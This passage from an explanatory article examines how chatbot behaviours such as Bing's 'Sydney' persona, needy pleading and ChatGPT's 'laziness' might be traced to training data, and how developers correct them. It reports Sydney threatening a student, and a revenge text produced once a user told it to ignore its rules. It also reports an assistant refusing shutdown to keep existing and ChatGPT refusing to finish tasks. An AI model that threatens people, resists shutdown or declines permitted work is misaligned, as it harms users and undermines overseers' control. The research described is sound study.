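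The threats to von Hagen are the best example. The model's training data didn't include the fact that he had published the chatbot's rules, but the chatbot could find this out by searching the web and treat it as a grievance. Search results probably explain why it singled him out, but not why it threatened him, since a chatbot could read the same tweets and remain polite.

When Thompson asked about von Hagen, the chatbot described the student and mentioned that he had tweeted its rules. Asked whether this bothered it, the chatbot said no, and that it appreciated his curiosity. It wrote a long description of possible revenge only after Thompson told it to pretend that the rules didn't apply. The text disappeared before he could save it.

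During about two hours of further conversation, Thompson found that searching usually made the chatbot less like Sydney. He thought each reply depended heavily on the one before, so an answer full of search results tended to bring back the ordinary Bing manner. This is one person's impression, but it is evidence against search as the main cause. Gupta's complaint also predates the publicity by nearly three months, so the chatbot could produce similar replies without press coverage of Sydney.

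### The first Sydney and its training data

Parakhin's most telling claim, made in both 2023 and 2026, is that Sydney first ran on a different model, "Turing-Megatron", which Microsoft developed with the chip company NVIDIA. In the 2026 interview he recalled that some users thought a person must be writing the replies, and that people complained the chatbot was "gaslighting" them. If Sydney behaved similarly on two separately trained models, Microsoft's work on both would be an obvious explanation.

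Gupta's complaint can't confirm this, because the model behind those replies is uncertain. According to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo said that some employees believed Microsoft's 2022 tests in India had used the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft's spokesperson denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the company eventually confirmed it.

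The November 2022 replies may therefore have come from an early GPT-4. If so, they came from the same family of models as the February incidents, and Parakhin's undated recollection is the only remaining evidence about the first model. That recollection seems to conflict with his 2023 statement that there had been no complaints of this type, although he may have regarded complaints about gaslighting as a different problem.

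"Gaslighting" is also a vague description. Users might apply it to any chatbot that gets a fact wrong and then insists that they are mistaken, as Bing Chat did in the argument about *Avatar*. Language models often state false things confidently, even without a designed personality. It would be more striking if the first Sydney had threatened people or declared its love, but Parakhin doesn't mention either.

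The training data for the likely model is public. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft and NVIDIA model with 530 billion parameters. The identification is an inference from the model's name, which matches Parakhin's description. The corpus includes pages from a 2021 crawl, so this model can't have powered the tests that began in late 2020. Parakhin said Sydney had been running for about a year by February 2023, and the model could have powered a version that started then.

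The model trained on 270 billion tokens from 15 datasets. The table groups them by type and compares their sampling weights with the effective weights calculated earlier for GPT-3.

| Type of text | Megatron-Turing | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 38.1% | 61.7% |
| Pages that Reddit users linked to | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Books | 16.2% | 15.9% |
| News | 9.0% | – |
| Stack Exchange | 5.7% | – |
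| Wikipedia | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| Scientific text, code and a set of stories | 7.0% | – |

None of the 15 datasets consists of chat logs, social-media posts or Reddit comments. Stack Exchange is the only one made up of exchanges between users, and those are mostly questions and answers. The crawled pages must include some forum threads. If their share of the crawl was about 9%, as in the crawl that Wettig and colleagues sorted, they would make up roughly 3.5% of the training mixture. That estimate is uncertain because the developers filtered out around 80% of the crawled text, which may have changed the share of forum threads.

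Smith and colleagues trained the filter to recognise text resembling 800,000 examples of good documents. Of these, 62.5% came from the collection of pages linked on Reddit, and most of the rest came from Wikipedia. Reddit users' choices therefore influenced which crawled text the filter favoured, as well as the dataset built directly from their links.

If this model was behind the first Sydney, it could have learned a possessive or hostile manner without much text from social media. Books had more than four times the estimated weight of forum threads in the crawl, and they included fiction, which has plenty of jealous lovers and threats. The published mixture is therefore a reason to doubt that forums were the main source, but pretraining could still have supplied the manner.

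A resemblance between the two versions of Sydney would also fit that broader idea. Smith and colleagues built largely on the method used for GPT-3, and the two training mixtures have almost the same shares of books and pages linked on Reddit. GPT-4's mixture may have been similar, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed it. Models trained separately on similar collections could learn similar characters, so Sydney having the same manner on two base models wouldn't by itself show that Microsoft's shaping caused it.

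ChatGPT's behaviour is some evidence for causes specific to Bing Chat. Its underlying model was presumably trained on web text with most of these features, but OpenAI's post-training gave ChatGPT a different manner. This comparison can't separate the effects of deliberate shaping and missing RLHF, because ChatGPT both had RLHF and lacked Sydney's designed personality. Microsoft could separate them by giving the early GPT-4 the Sydney prompt and example dialogues, with and without RLHF, and repeating the same conversations. Running the model without any of Microsoft's additions would also show how much of Sydney's behaviour was already in it.

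## How a behaviour is traced to particular training data

Rerunning the Bing conversations with and without RLHF would show which stage of training produced Sydney's manner, but not which texts led the model to plead or threaten. Researchers have four main ways to trace a behaviour to particular texts, and those that give better evidence of a cause generally require more resources.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces |
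|---|---|---|
| Exact-text search | A reply and the whole training corpus | Documents containing the same words |
| Screening with a persona vector | The model's activations and a set of example texts | A score for how far each text should push the model towards a trait |
| Influence functions | The model's weights, a reply and candidate training texts | An estimate of how much each text raised or lowered the reply's probability |
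| Removal and retraining | The corpus, the training code and the computing power to train again | The measured change in behaviour |

### Exact-text search

The method that needs the least computation is to search the corpus for the chatbot's own words. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace on an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The program can therefore look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary, without scanning all 4.6 trillion tokens.

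OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of a reply that occur word for word in the training data. To discard stock phrases, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well their vocabulary matches the user's message and the reply. The system runs on one server without graphics processors, though its index is stored on 40 terabytes of fast storage.

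In one of the developers' examples, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the search matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in the story to fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase there or from other pages about hobbits.

Exact search also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with the variable names changed. OLMoTrace did well on stretches of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on stretches longer than 15, because every new name broke the match. A plea that the model has adapted to a user's name and situation would be hard to trace for the same reason.

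Even a very rare sentence will almost always produce a match. Suppose that a particular pleading sentence turns up only once in every trillion tokens. A corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens would then hold 4.6 copies on average, and the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − e^(−4.6) ≈ 99%.

If a particular courteous goodbye is a thousand times as common as the plea, the corpus holds about 4,600 copies of it. To explain why the chatbot produced the plea rather than the goodbye, researchers would have to show that pleading texts raised the probability of the plea more than control texts of the same length, source and subject, such as courteous farewells from the same forums. They would also need a way to measure each text's effect.

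### Screening with a persona vector

Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, also used them to predict how a set of examples would change a model before anyone trained on it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Here x is the user's message, y is the reply in the dataset, and y′ is the reply the model would write by itself. The terms a(x, y) and a(x, y′) are the activations at one layer for each reply, and v is the persona vector. The score measures how much further the dataset's reply lies in the trait's direction than the model's own reply does.

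Suppose a needy reply in the dataset measures 7 in the "needy" direction. If the model's own reply measures 2, the score is the difference, 5, and training on the example should make the model needier. If the model's own reply already measures 6.5, the score is 0.5, and training on the example should have little effect.

Kowal and colleagues took 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples. A simpler version, which they call a vector filter, took 57 seconds, mostly because it doesn't generate the model's own replies. At that speed, scoring the 3.1 billion documents used to pretrain OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model would take about five and a half years on one machine, which is feasible if a developer spreads the work over several hundred. The vector filter is also easier to apply to pretraining documents, because they don't come as messages and replies.

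Kowal and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. They took four fine-tuning datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, ranked the examples by score, and fine-tuned models without the highest-scoring ones. A second model rated the resulting replies as substantially less evil. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset.

Screening works worst when the harmful examples don't look like the trait. On a dataset of mistakes in school mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the examples that made the model more evil. A wrong sum doesn't look malicious, but training on many of them can make a model more so. Similarly, examples of gushing customer service might make a chatbot clingy without scoring high for neediness.

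The researchers also screened OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English conversations raised a base model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest raised it to 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. The improvement is useful but small, and some of it may come from training on less data, since the score generally rose with the amount of data.

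A text can also score high but have little effect on replies. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the thousand web documents that most activated each misalignment feature, the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but human-written documents of this kind didn't reliably produce misaligned answers. The top-ranked documents came mainly from blogs, opinion posts and fan sites' descriptions of fictional characters, so they give little particular reason to suspect forums.

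Vetter and colleagues included a control that most traces lack. They had a model write one set of questions and answers based on the top-ranked documents and another based on randomly chosen ones. Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time after fine-tuning on the first set, compared with 4.0% after fine-tuning on the second. The content of the selected documents therefore mattered, as well as the format of the examples.

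### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if its training data contained one more copy of a text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence of a training text z is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The model's weights are θ, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of a needy reply. The gradient ∇f gives the rate at which f rises as each weight increases. L is the model's penalty for predicting the training example z badly, and ∇L gives the rate at which that penalty rises. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights to lower the penalty. The Hessian H describes how steeply the penalty on the whole training set curves around the current weights. Its inverse shrinks changes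 to the weights that would sharply raise the penalty on the rest of the data.

For a model with a single weight, if ∇f is 2, ∇L is −3 and H is 4, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. If H is 40, the influence falls to 0.15, because the other texts constrain that weight more tightly. Dividing the influence by the number of training texts gives the predicted effect of one extra copy of the text.

A 52-billion-parameter model has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so nobody can compute it directly. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and simplifies each one. They still had to compute a gradient for every candidate text. For most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, only a fraction of the corpus. In a timing test by Kowal and colleagues, influence functions took 1,161 seconds for 1,000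 examples, excluding the work on the Hessian. That was about eight times as long as projection onto a persona vector.

Grosse and colleagues found that the texts that most influenced a model's reply resembled it more abstractly when the model was larger. In one test, an assistant had refused to consent to being shut down, saying it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of tokens with this reply but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which were accustomed to "existing under their own authority".

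For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text the researchers found was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. This is probably the closest that published research has come to tracing a needy reply to its training data, but it covers only one reply, and the researchers may have missed more influential texts in the part of the corpus they didn't search.

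The influence was also spread over many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. For a reply about trading safety for helpfulness, the most influential passage in the largest model had an influence of 0.126, which means that one extra copy of it would raise the reply's probability by about 13%.

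The researchers also found that a training text noticeably influenced a reply only when phrases resembling the prompt came before phrases resembling the reply. A post in which "I have to go" is followed by "please don't leave" could therefore teach the model to plead after a goodbye, while a post with the lines reversed would have little effect. When the assistant played a role, the most influential texts were mainly examples or descriptions of similar behaviour, which the researchers take as a sign of imitation.

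All these estimates are for pretrained models, although the replies came from a larger fine-tuned assistant. The estimates indicate which texts helped make a reply possible, but not why the assistant gave that reply rather than another.

Influence scores, unlike exact search, would allow a comparison with control texts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand pleading posts have an average influence of 0.004 on a needy reply, and a thousand courteous farewells from the same forums average 0.003. The pleading would then account for at most 0.001 of the posts' average influence, and the rest would come from what the two groups share, such as informal English and the subject of leaving.

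Later work gives reasons to be careful with the scores. The formula describes a tiny change around the finished weights, but a model retrained from scratch may develop differently. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the effect of adjusting the finished model to a new text while keeping it close to its original state, not against retraining, which would have taken too much computation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted data.

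In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on cases with a known answer. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so it could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it. When a single document stated each fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, under 10% of the right documents ranked in its top 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding texts that copied the format of the test question but not its content reduced TRAK's success almost to zero.

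The evidence in each document usually lay in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole text diluted it. The standard gradient made this worse. If the model gives a token probability p, that gradient is 1 − p times the gradient of the token's log-odds, so for a token predicted with 99% confidence it is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient instead and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes improved the methods' success by 35 to 72 percentage points on their tests.

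### Removal and retraining

Retraining a model without the suspect texts measures their effect directly, but even modest versions of this test take a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU, to check its attributions by retraining.

Retraining a model without the documents blamed for a behaviour can show that the trace was poor. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the sources of toxic replies in a 160-million-parameter model. The model was trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's corpus. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents cut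 it by 33%, but also made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common words such as "the" and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens instead and subtracted their influence on non-toxic replies, which serves much the same purpose as a matched control. Penalising about 2% of the tokens during pretraining cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

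That result is better evidence than most that particular passages of web text contribute to a chatbot's hostility, at least in small models. It doesn't show how much of the toxicity they caused, because a penalty teaches the model to avoid those tokens, while removing them only stops it learning from them. Matlin and colleagues also point out that a change to the data can succeed even if the reason for making it was wrong. If removing forum posts made a chatbot less needy, the pleading in them could have caused the neediness, but their informal style could equally have caused it.

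Chance differences between training runs are another problem. If the rate of needy replies varies from run to run with a standard deviation s, the difference between the average of k runs with the text and k without it has a standard error of

s × √(2/k).

If s is 2 percentage points, the standard error is 2.8 points with one run of each kind, so a real fall of 3 points would be hard to tell from chance. With eight runs of each kind, the standard error is 1 point. Tice and colleagues did only one run per corpus, so they would have found it hard to establish an effect much smaller than the ones they reported for text about AI.

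Planting a distinctive habit in the data is a cheaper way to get a causal answer. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories containing helpful characters and dismissive ones. When told not to do something, one type mentioned bees and the other mentioned crows. The animal the assistant later mentioned showed which characters had influenced it. Helpful, polite characters had the most influence, presumably because they resemble the assistant. A clingy but kind character in a story might therefore affect a chatbot more than an abusive stranger on a forum would, though nobody seems to have tested that. The method shows what a model can pick up from new text, but provides less evidence about where it learned its existing habits.

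### Glitch tokens: a trace that held

Outsiders could find the source of some odd behaviour without these methods. Glitch tokens are strings that make a language model respond strangely, and the most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes them as tokens that are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but almost or completely absent from the model's training text.

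Willison describes a later case in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. When a user asked GPT-4 to repeat "davidjl" with a space in front, it wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string is a single token in GPT-4's vocabulary. It may come from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts on r/counting, a forum where members count upwards, one number per comment.

Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, a LessWrong post about these tokens, worked out their probable history. The names of the most active counters appeared tens or hundreds of thousands of times in the Reddit data used to build the tokenizer, often enough to get tokens of their own. The developers then left the counting comments out of the model's training text, since bare numbers are of little use for training. The model therefore had a token for each name but almost no examples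 of its use. A token's internal representation starts out random and improves mainly when the token appears in training, so the model would have processed these names more or less as noise.

The vocabulary supports this account. Tokenizers number tokens roughly in the order they create them. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* lists "TheNitrome" as number 42,089 and "TheNitromeFan" as number 42,090. The shorter string apparently entered the vocabulary only as part of the username. The same post lists a count of 0 for both "TheNitromeFan" and "SolidGoldMagikarp" as separate tokens.

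Nobody outside OpenAI can count these names in the company's own data, and the commenters qualified their explanation with "probably". If they are right, other tokens that are rare in training should also cause trouble, and Land and Bartolo developed ways to find such tokens automatically in a range of models. A comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp III* suggests that terms from the game *Puzzle & Dragons* became glitch tokens in a similar way to the usernames. Researchers were still working on repairs in 2026, when *GlitchPatch* proposed splitting the affected text into different tokens without retraining the model.

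Glitch tokens are a case of Reddit data making chatbots behave oddly. This happened because text was missing from the models' training, not because they had learned to imitate anyone's manner.

### The winter break hypothesis: a trace that failed

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving shorter answers and refusing to finish tasks. OpenAI said this wasn't intentional and it was looking into a fix, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*. Some users suspected that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December.

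Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt according to CIO Dive, tested the idea. In a post of 11 December, quoted by Science Times (2023), he reported that GPT-4 Turbo wrote shorter answers when the system prompt gave a date in December rather than May. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* gives the averages as 4,086 characters for December and 4,298 for May, from 477 replies for each month. Under the test Lynch used, a difference of this size, about 5%, would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

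Others couldn't confirm Lynch's result. Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, objected that reply lengths don't follow the normal distribution that Lynch's test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Arawjo used a more suitable test and found no difference. CIO Dive also mentions users who had trouble reproducing the result.

The objection about the distribution is probably the weaker one, because Lynch's kind of test is usually reliable with uneven data when each group has hundreds of replies. A failed repeat matters more, but only if it includes enough replies. If BestHub's figures are right, reply lengths had a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters, so a repeat with 80 replies for each month would detect the difference little more than half the time. An effect of the date is therefore unconfirmed, but a small one may exist.

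Even a well-established date effect would not have shown that the laziness came from people's habits in December, because Lynch changed the prompt and not the training data. If the model had learned from its training data when people work less, it should also write less when told that it is August or a Sunday, and December texts in that data should show people doing less. The timing also fits poorly, since users had begun complaining in November. And answers that are 5% shorter don't explain why ChatGPT would refuse to complete a task.

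### Why tone is harder to trace than a fact

Facts usually come with distinctive words. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout the experiments by Yu and colleagues because the questions and the right documents shared unusual names or attributes. Needy behaviour is harder to find this way, because a message such as "Please stay a little longer" consists of common words, and another needy message may use none of them.

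Tone also has far more possible sources than a single fact does. Attribution became less reliable when 50 documents taught the same fact, and millions of documents may have taught a chatbot how people plead. A courteous goodbye resembles a needy one in format and subject, so the search could wrongly identify many texts in the corpus as sources. A researcher can delete every page that gives Marie Curie's birthplace, but there is no clear set of needy texts to delete, because neediness overlaps with affection, politeness and grief.

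The texts may not even share a subject. For some of the features that Vetter and colleagues studied, especially those for sarcasm, no topic made up more than a tenth of the top-ranked documents, which had only a mocking or cynical style in common.

It is also harder to specify what a trace should explain for tone than for a fact, because a fact can come down to one token, such as "Warsaw", while tone runs through a whole reply. Kowal and colleagues traced a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Standard influence functions linked it to training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers traced the activation of an "evil" vector instead of the exact words, they found texts about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Tracing a neediness vector would probably work better than tracing a single pleading sentence, but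 it would depend on having a vector that captures neediness.

### What outsiders can test

Lynch could change only the date in the prompt because GPT-4 Turbo is a closed model. Its users see the replies, but not the weights, the activations or the training corpus. They can compare prompts and product versions, which may reveal a trigger, but they can't run any of the four methods in the table. OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's goblins to a reward because its staff had the training records, so outsiders can't repeat that work.

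Glitch tokens were an exception because both the vocabulary and the Reddit usernames were public. When a company publishes a model's weights, as Google does for Gemma, outsiders can compute persona vectors and influence scores. Without the training corpus, though, they have to use substitute texts, as Vetter and colleagues did, and can't know whether the model was trained on them.

Researchers with enough money can use all four methods on fully open models such as OLMo. They can test whether forum text makes such a model needier, but the result may not apply to a commercial chatbot with a different corpus and post-training. Results also depend on the model's size. In the shutdown test, results from an 810-million-parameter model would have led researchers to church history, while those from the 52-billion-parameter model led them to Hal.

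## How developers correct inherited patterns

Developers can change a chatbot's manner without knowing which texts it came from. Nobody has traced Gemma's outbursts to particular documents, yet training on 280 preference pairs almost eliminated them. Other remedies change the pretraining corpus or are applied while the chatbot is in use. Changes to the corpus are expensive to test because a developer has to pretrain a model to see the effect. Most published tests measure toxicity (insulting, hateful or obscene language) or malice, so applying their results to neediness involves some guesswork.

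### Filtering the corpus

The simplest remedy is to remove the offending text. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the model's developers scored web documents in nine languages for toxicity and removed the most toxic 5% in each. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining filters for sexual content and personal data with later training on the principles the model should follow.

Ordinary quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a quality classifier based on OpenWebText. The classifier removed 45% of all sentences but only 30.7% of those that harm filters had flagged, so the proportion of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter.

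Filters built to detect harm also make mistakes. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) presents one designed to separate harmful pages from pages that only discuss harm. About 12% of the pages it labels toxic are not toxic, and it misses 19% of the toxic pages.

Cruder filters can remove writing about particular groups of people. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters on web sentences. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show how much writing about each group a developer would lose overall. Two annotators judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases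 where the filters disagreed, which may make them look worse than they are on ordinary text.

Filtering can be more precise if it removes single tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this method to reduce models' medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. But medicine has its own vocabulary, and a filter for clingy uses of "please don't go" would have to distinguish them from expressions of grief and ordinary affection that use the same words.

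### Adding toxic text on purpose

Removing toxic text can also make toxicity harder to control later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added varying numbers of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that these made up between 0 and 25% of each model's training data. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic.

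The idea comes from how networks store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, for j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for slang, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from slang. In a very small test network, a concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. More 4chan text might therefore give toxicity a cleaner direction, which developers could suppress with less damage.

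The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, for models whose training data contained either no 4chan text or 10% 4chan text. The steering is meant to reduce toxicity.

| Remedy | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
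| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without a remedy, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic, as the web explanation predicts. With any of the remedies, the model trained on 4chan text ended up less toxic than the clean model, though the difference after SFT was small. Strong steering made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did little such damage, and on ToxiGen it still worked better than medium steering of the clean model.

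Toxicity after steering was lowest when around 10% of the training data was hostile forum text, and it rose again beyond that. Li and colleagues trained each model twice, but they didn't test whether the same amount of other informal text would have helped. The result resembles the finding by Tice and colleagues that early documents about badly behaved AIs left a model less misaligned after post-training. A developer who deletes every hostile forum thread may therefore have a chatbot whose remaining hostility is harder to train away.

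### Labelling undesirable text

A developer can also keep undesirable text but mark it. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored each sentence or line with a function such as a toxicity classifier, then put a "good" marker before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learns from both kinds of text, and the developer later prompts it with the "good" marker. The model lost some general ability with this method. The researchers suspected that this was because text without markers had become unfamiliar, and that leaving some sentences unmarked would help.

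Li and colleagues compared their models with one trained on a similar scheme from 2023, which began each text with a label calling it a toxic or non-toxic post. Such labels evidently help more with some prompts than with others. When the model was asked for a non-toxic post, its toxicity fell to 19.0 on ToxiGen but was still 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, just below the clean model's 31.2.

Later schemes place the warning inside the text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token throughout unsafe passages, and the system then avoids continuations that make that token likely. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each segment and ends the text after any segment marked "unsafe". Using the same format in post-training teaches the chatbot to check its own replies as it writes them.

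Labels can also identify a text's source, which is more relevant to the problem of forum manners. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) placed each page's web address before its text during training. Giving the model Wikipedia's address then made its output less toxic, and the address helped more than it did with a model trained without labels. A chatbot could presumably learn from such labels that forum manners belong on forums. However, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) points out that making a model easier to steer also makes it easier to steer towards harmful text.

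### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

Minder and colleagues went further and wrote the desired character into the training corpus. They took every document that their classifier rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text, together about a tenth of all documents. A Qwen model, guided by a written constitution, inserted a short first-person comment at a random point in each document, responding to the text so far. Each comment began with the same special marker that later opens the assistant's turn in a chat. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text.

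Post-training then has to connect this character to the assistant, a step the researchers call persona binding. They used 300,000 short exchanges, 90% of them ordinary requests, in which the same Qwen model had written the answers in the same character.

The researchers compared models that received the comments throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, in both, or not at all. Comments throughout pretraining made the 3-billion-parameter model follow the constitution more closely. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, it chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the models without early comments put learning and creativity first. Neither comments added only in midtraining nor filtering out the harmful documents produced this improvement on the dilemmas.

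Models that first received the comments in midtraining resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) at least as well as models that had them from the beginning.

In smaller models, comments in the third person did little for constitution-following, which suggests that the character has to comment in the first person. The improvement on dilemmas disappeared when post-training used the datasets' original answers. The researchers also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The finished assistant still cited such articles 21% as often as it would have without the removal, while the ordinary model never did. The assistant had therefore retained something it learned from the comments.

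After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, direct harmful requests succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, up from about 2%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry training prevented the increase. The models with early comments still did better on values than the others, though all of them got worse.

In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the improvement on dilemmas was only about 2 points. Minder and colleagues find the larger effect in the larger model encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They measured values by the probability the models gave each option, because the models often hedged or refused in free-form answers. The method may work for tone, perhaps with comments that respond calmly to farewells, but this hasn't been shown.

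### Training an assistant's character

Character training works on a finished model and costs far less than training a new one. Companies disclose little about how they do it, but some publish the character they are aiming for. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude dates from January 2026, and the company also trains Claude on stories and documents based on it. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, lists the traits OpenAI wants its models to show.

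Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete procedure in *Open Character Training* and tested it with 11 characters on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma assistants. For each character, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model answered a set of prompts with these statements as instructions, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. Finally, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and SFT trained it on this text.

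To test whether the character had become the default, the researchers inserted an ordinary reply from the original model into a conversation and asked the trained model to continue. They then used a classifier to identify the character from the continuation. It scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the final stage, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84, because the models more often reverted to the generic assistant.

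The procedure also made models from different companies more alike. Before training, Gemma chose "anxious" more readily than any other trait in one version of the test, and the three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the same "loving" character, the correlation was 0.87. The preference pairs and the 12,000 texts each model wrote itself could override much of what it had inherited from its own corpus and earlier training.

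One of the 11 characters was a timid assistant that "constantly seeks reassurance", so the same procedure can train something close to neediness into a model. Maiya and colleagues didn't try to remove neediness from a model that already had it. They report that the benign characters caused little or no loss of ability. This is mostly right, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47.5%.

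### Preventing a trait during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data can contain both a useful skill and an unwanted manner, such as good medical advice in a clingy tone. Chen and colleagues found another use for persona vectors, called preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector to the model's activations during training. The developer chooses the strength and removes the vector after training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector already supplies the trait, so the model doesn't need to change in that direction to fit the data.

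In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) independently tested preventative steering, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on moderately evil answers, the model had an evil score of 34.3 out of 100 without steering and 1.3 with it. When the answers were much more evil, the scores were 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. Steering hardly worked against a tendency to make things up, lowering that score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

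Preventative steering could also weaken a trait the model already had. Suppose matching the training answers requires an activation of 5 in the evil direction and the model's own is 1. Ordinary training pushes it up. If the researchers add 7, the total of 8 is too high, so training pushes the model's own activation down. Grant and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind, but it only partly explains why steering protects the model, because cancelling the upward push did little by itself.

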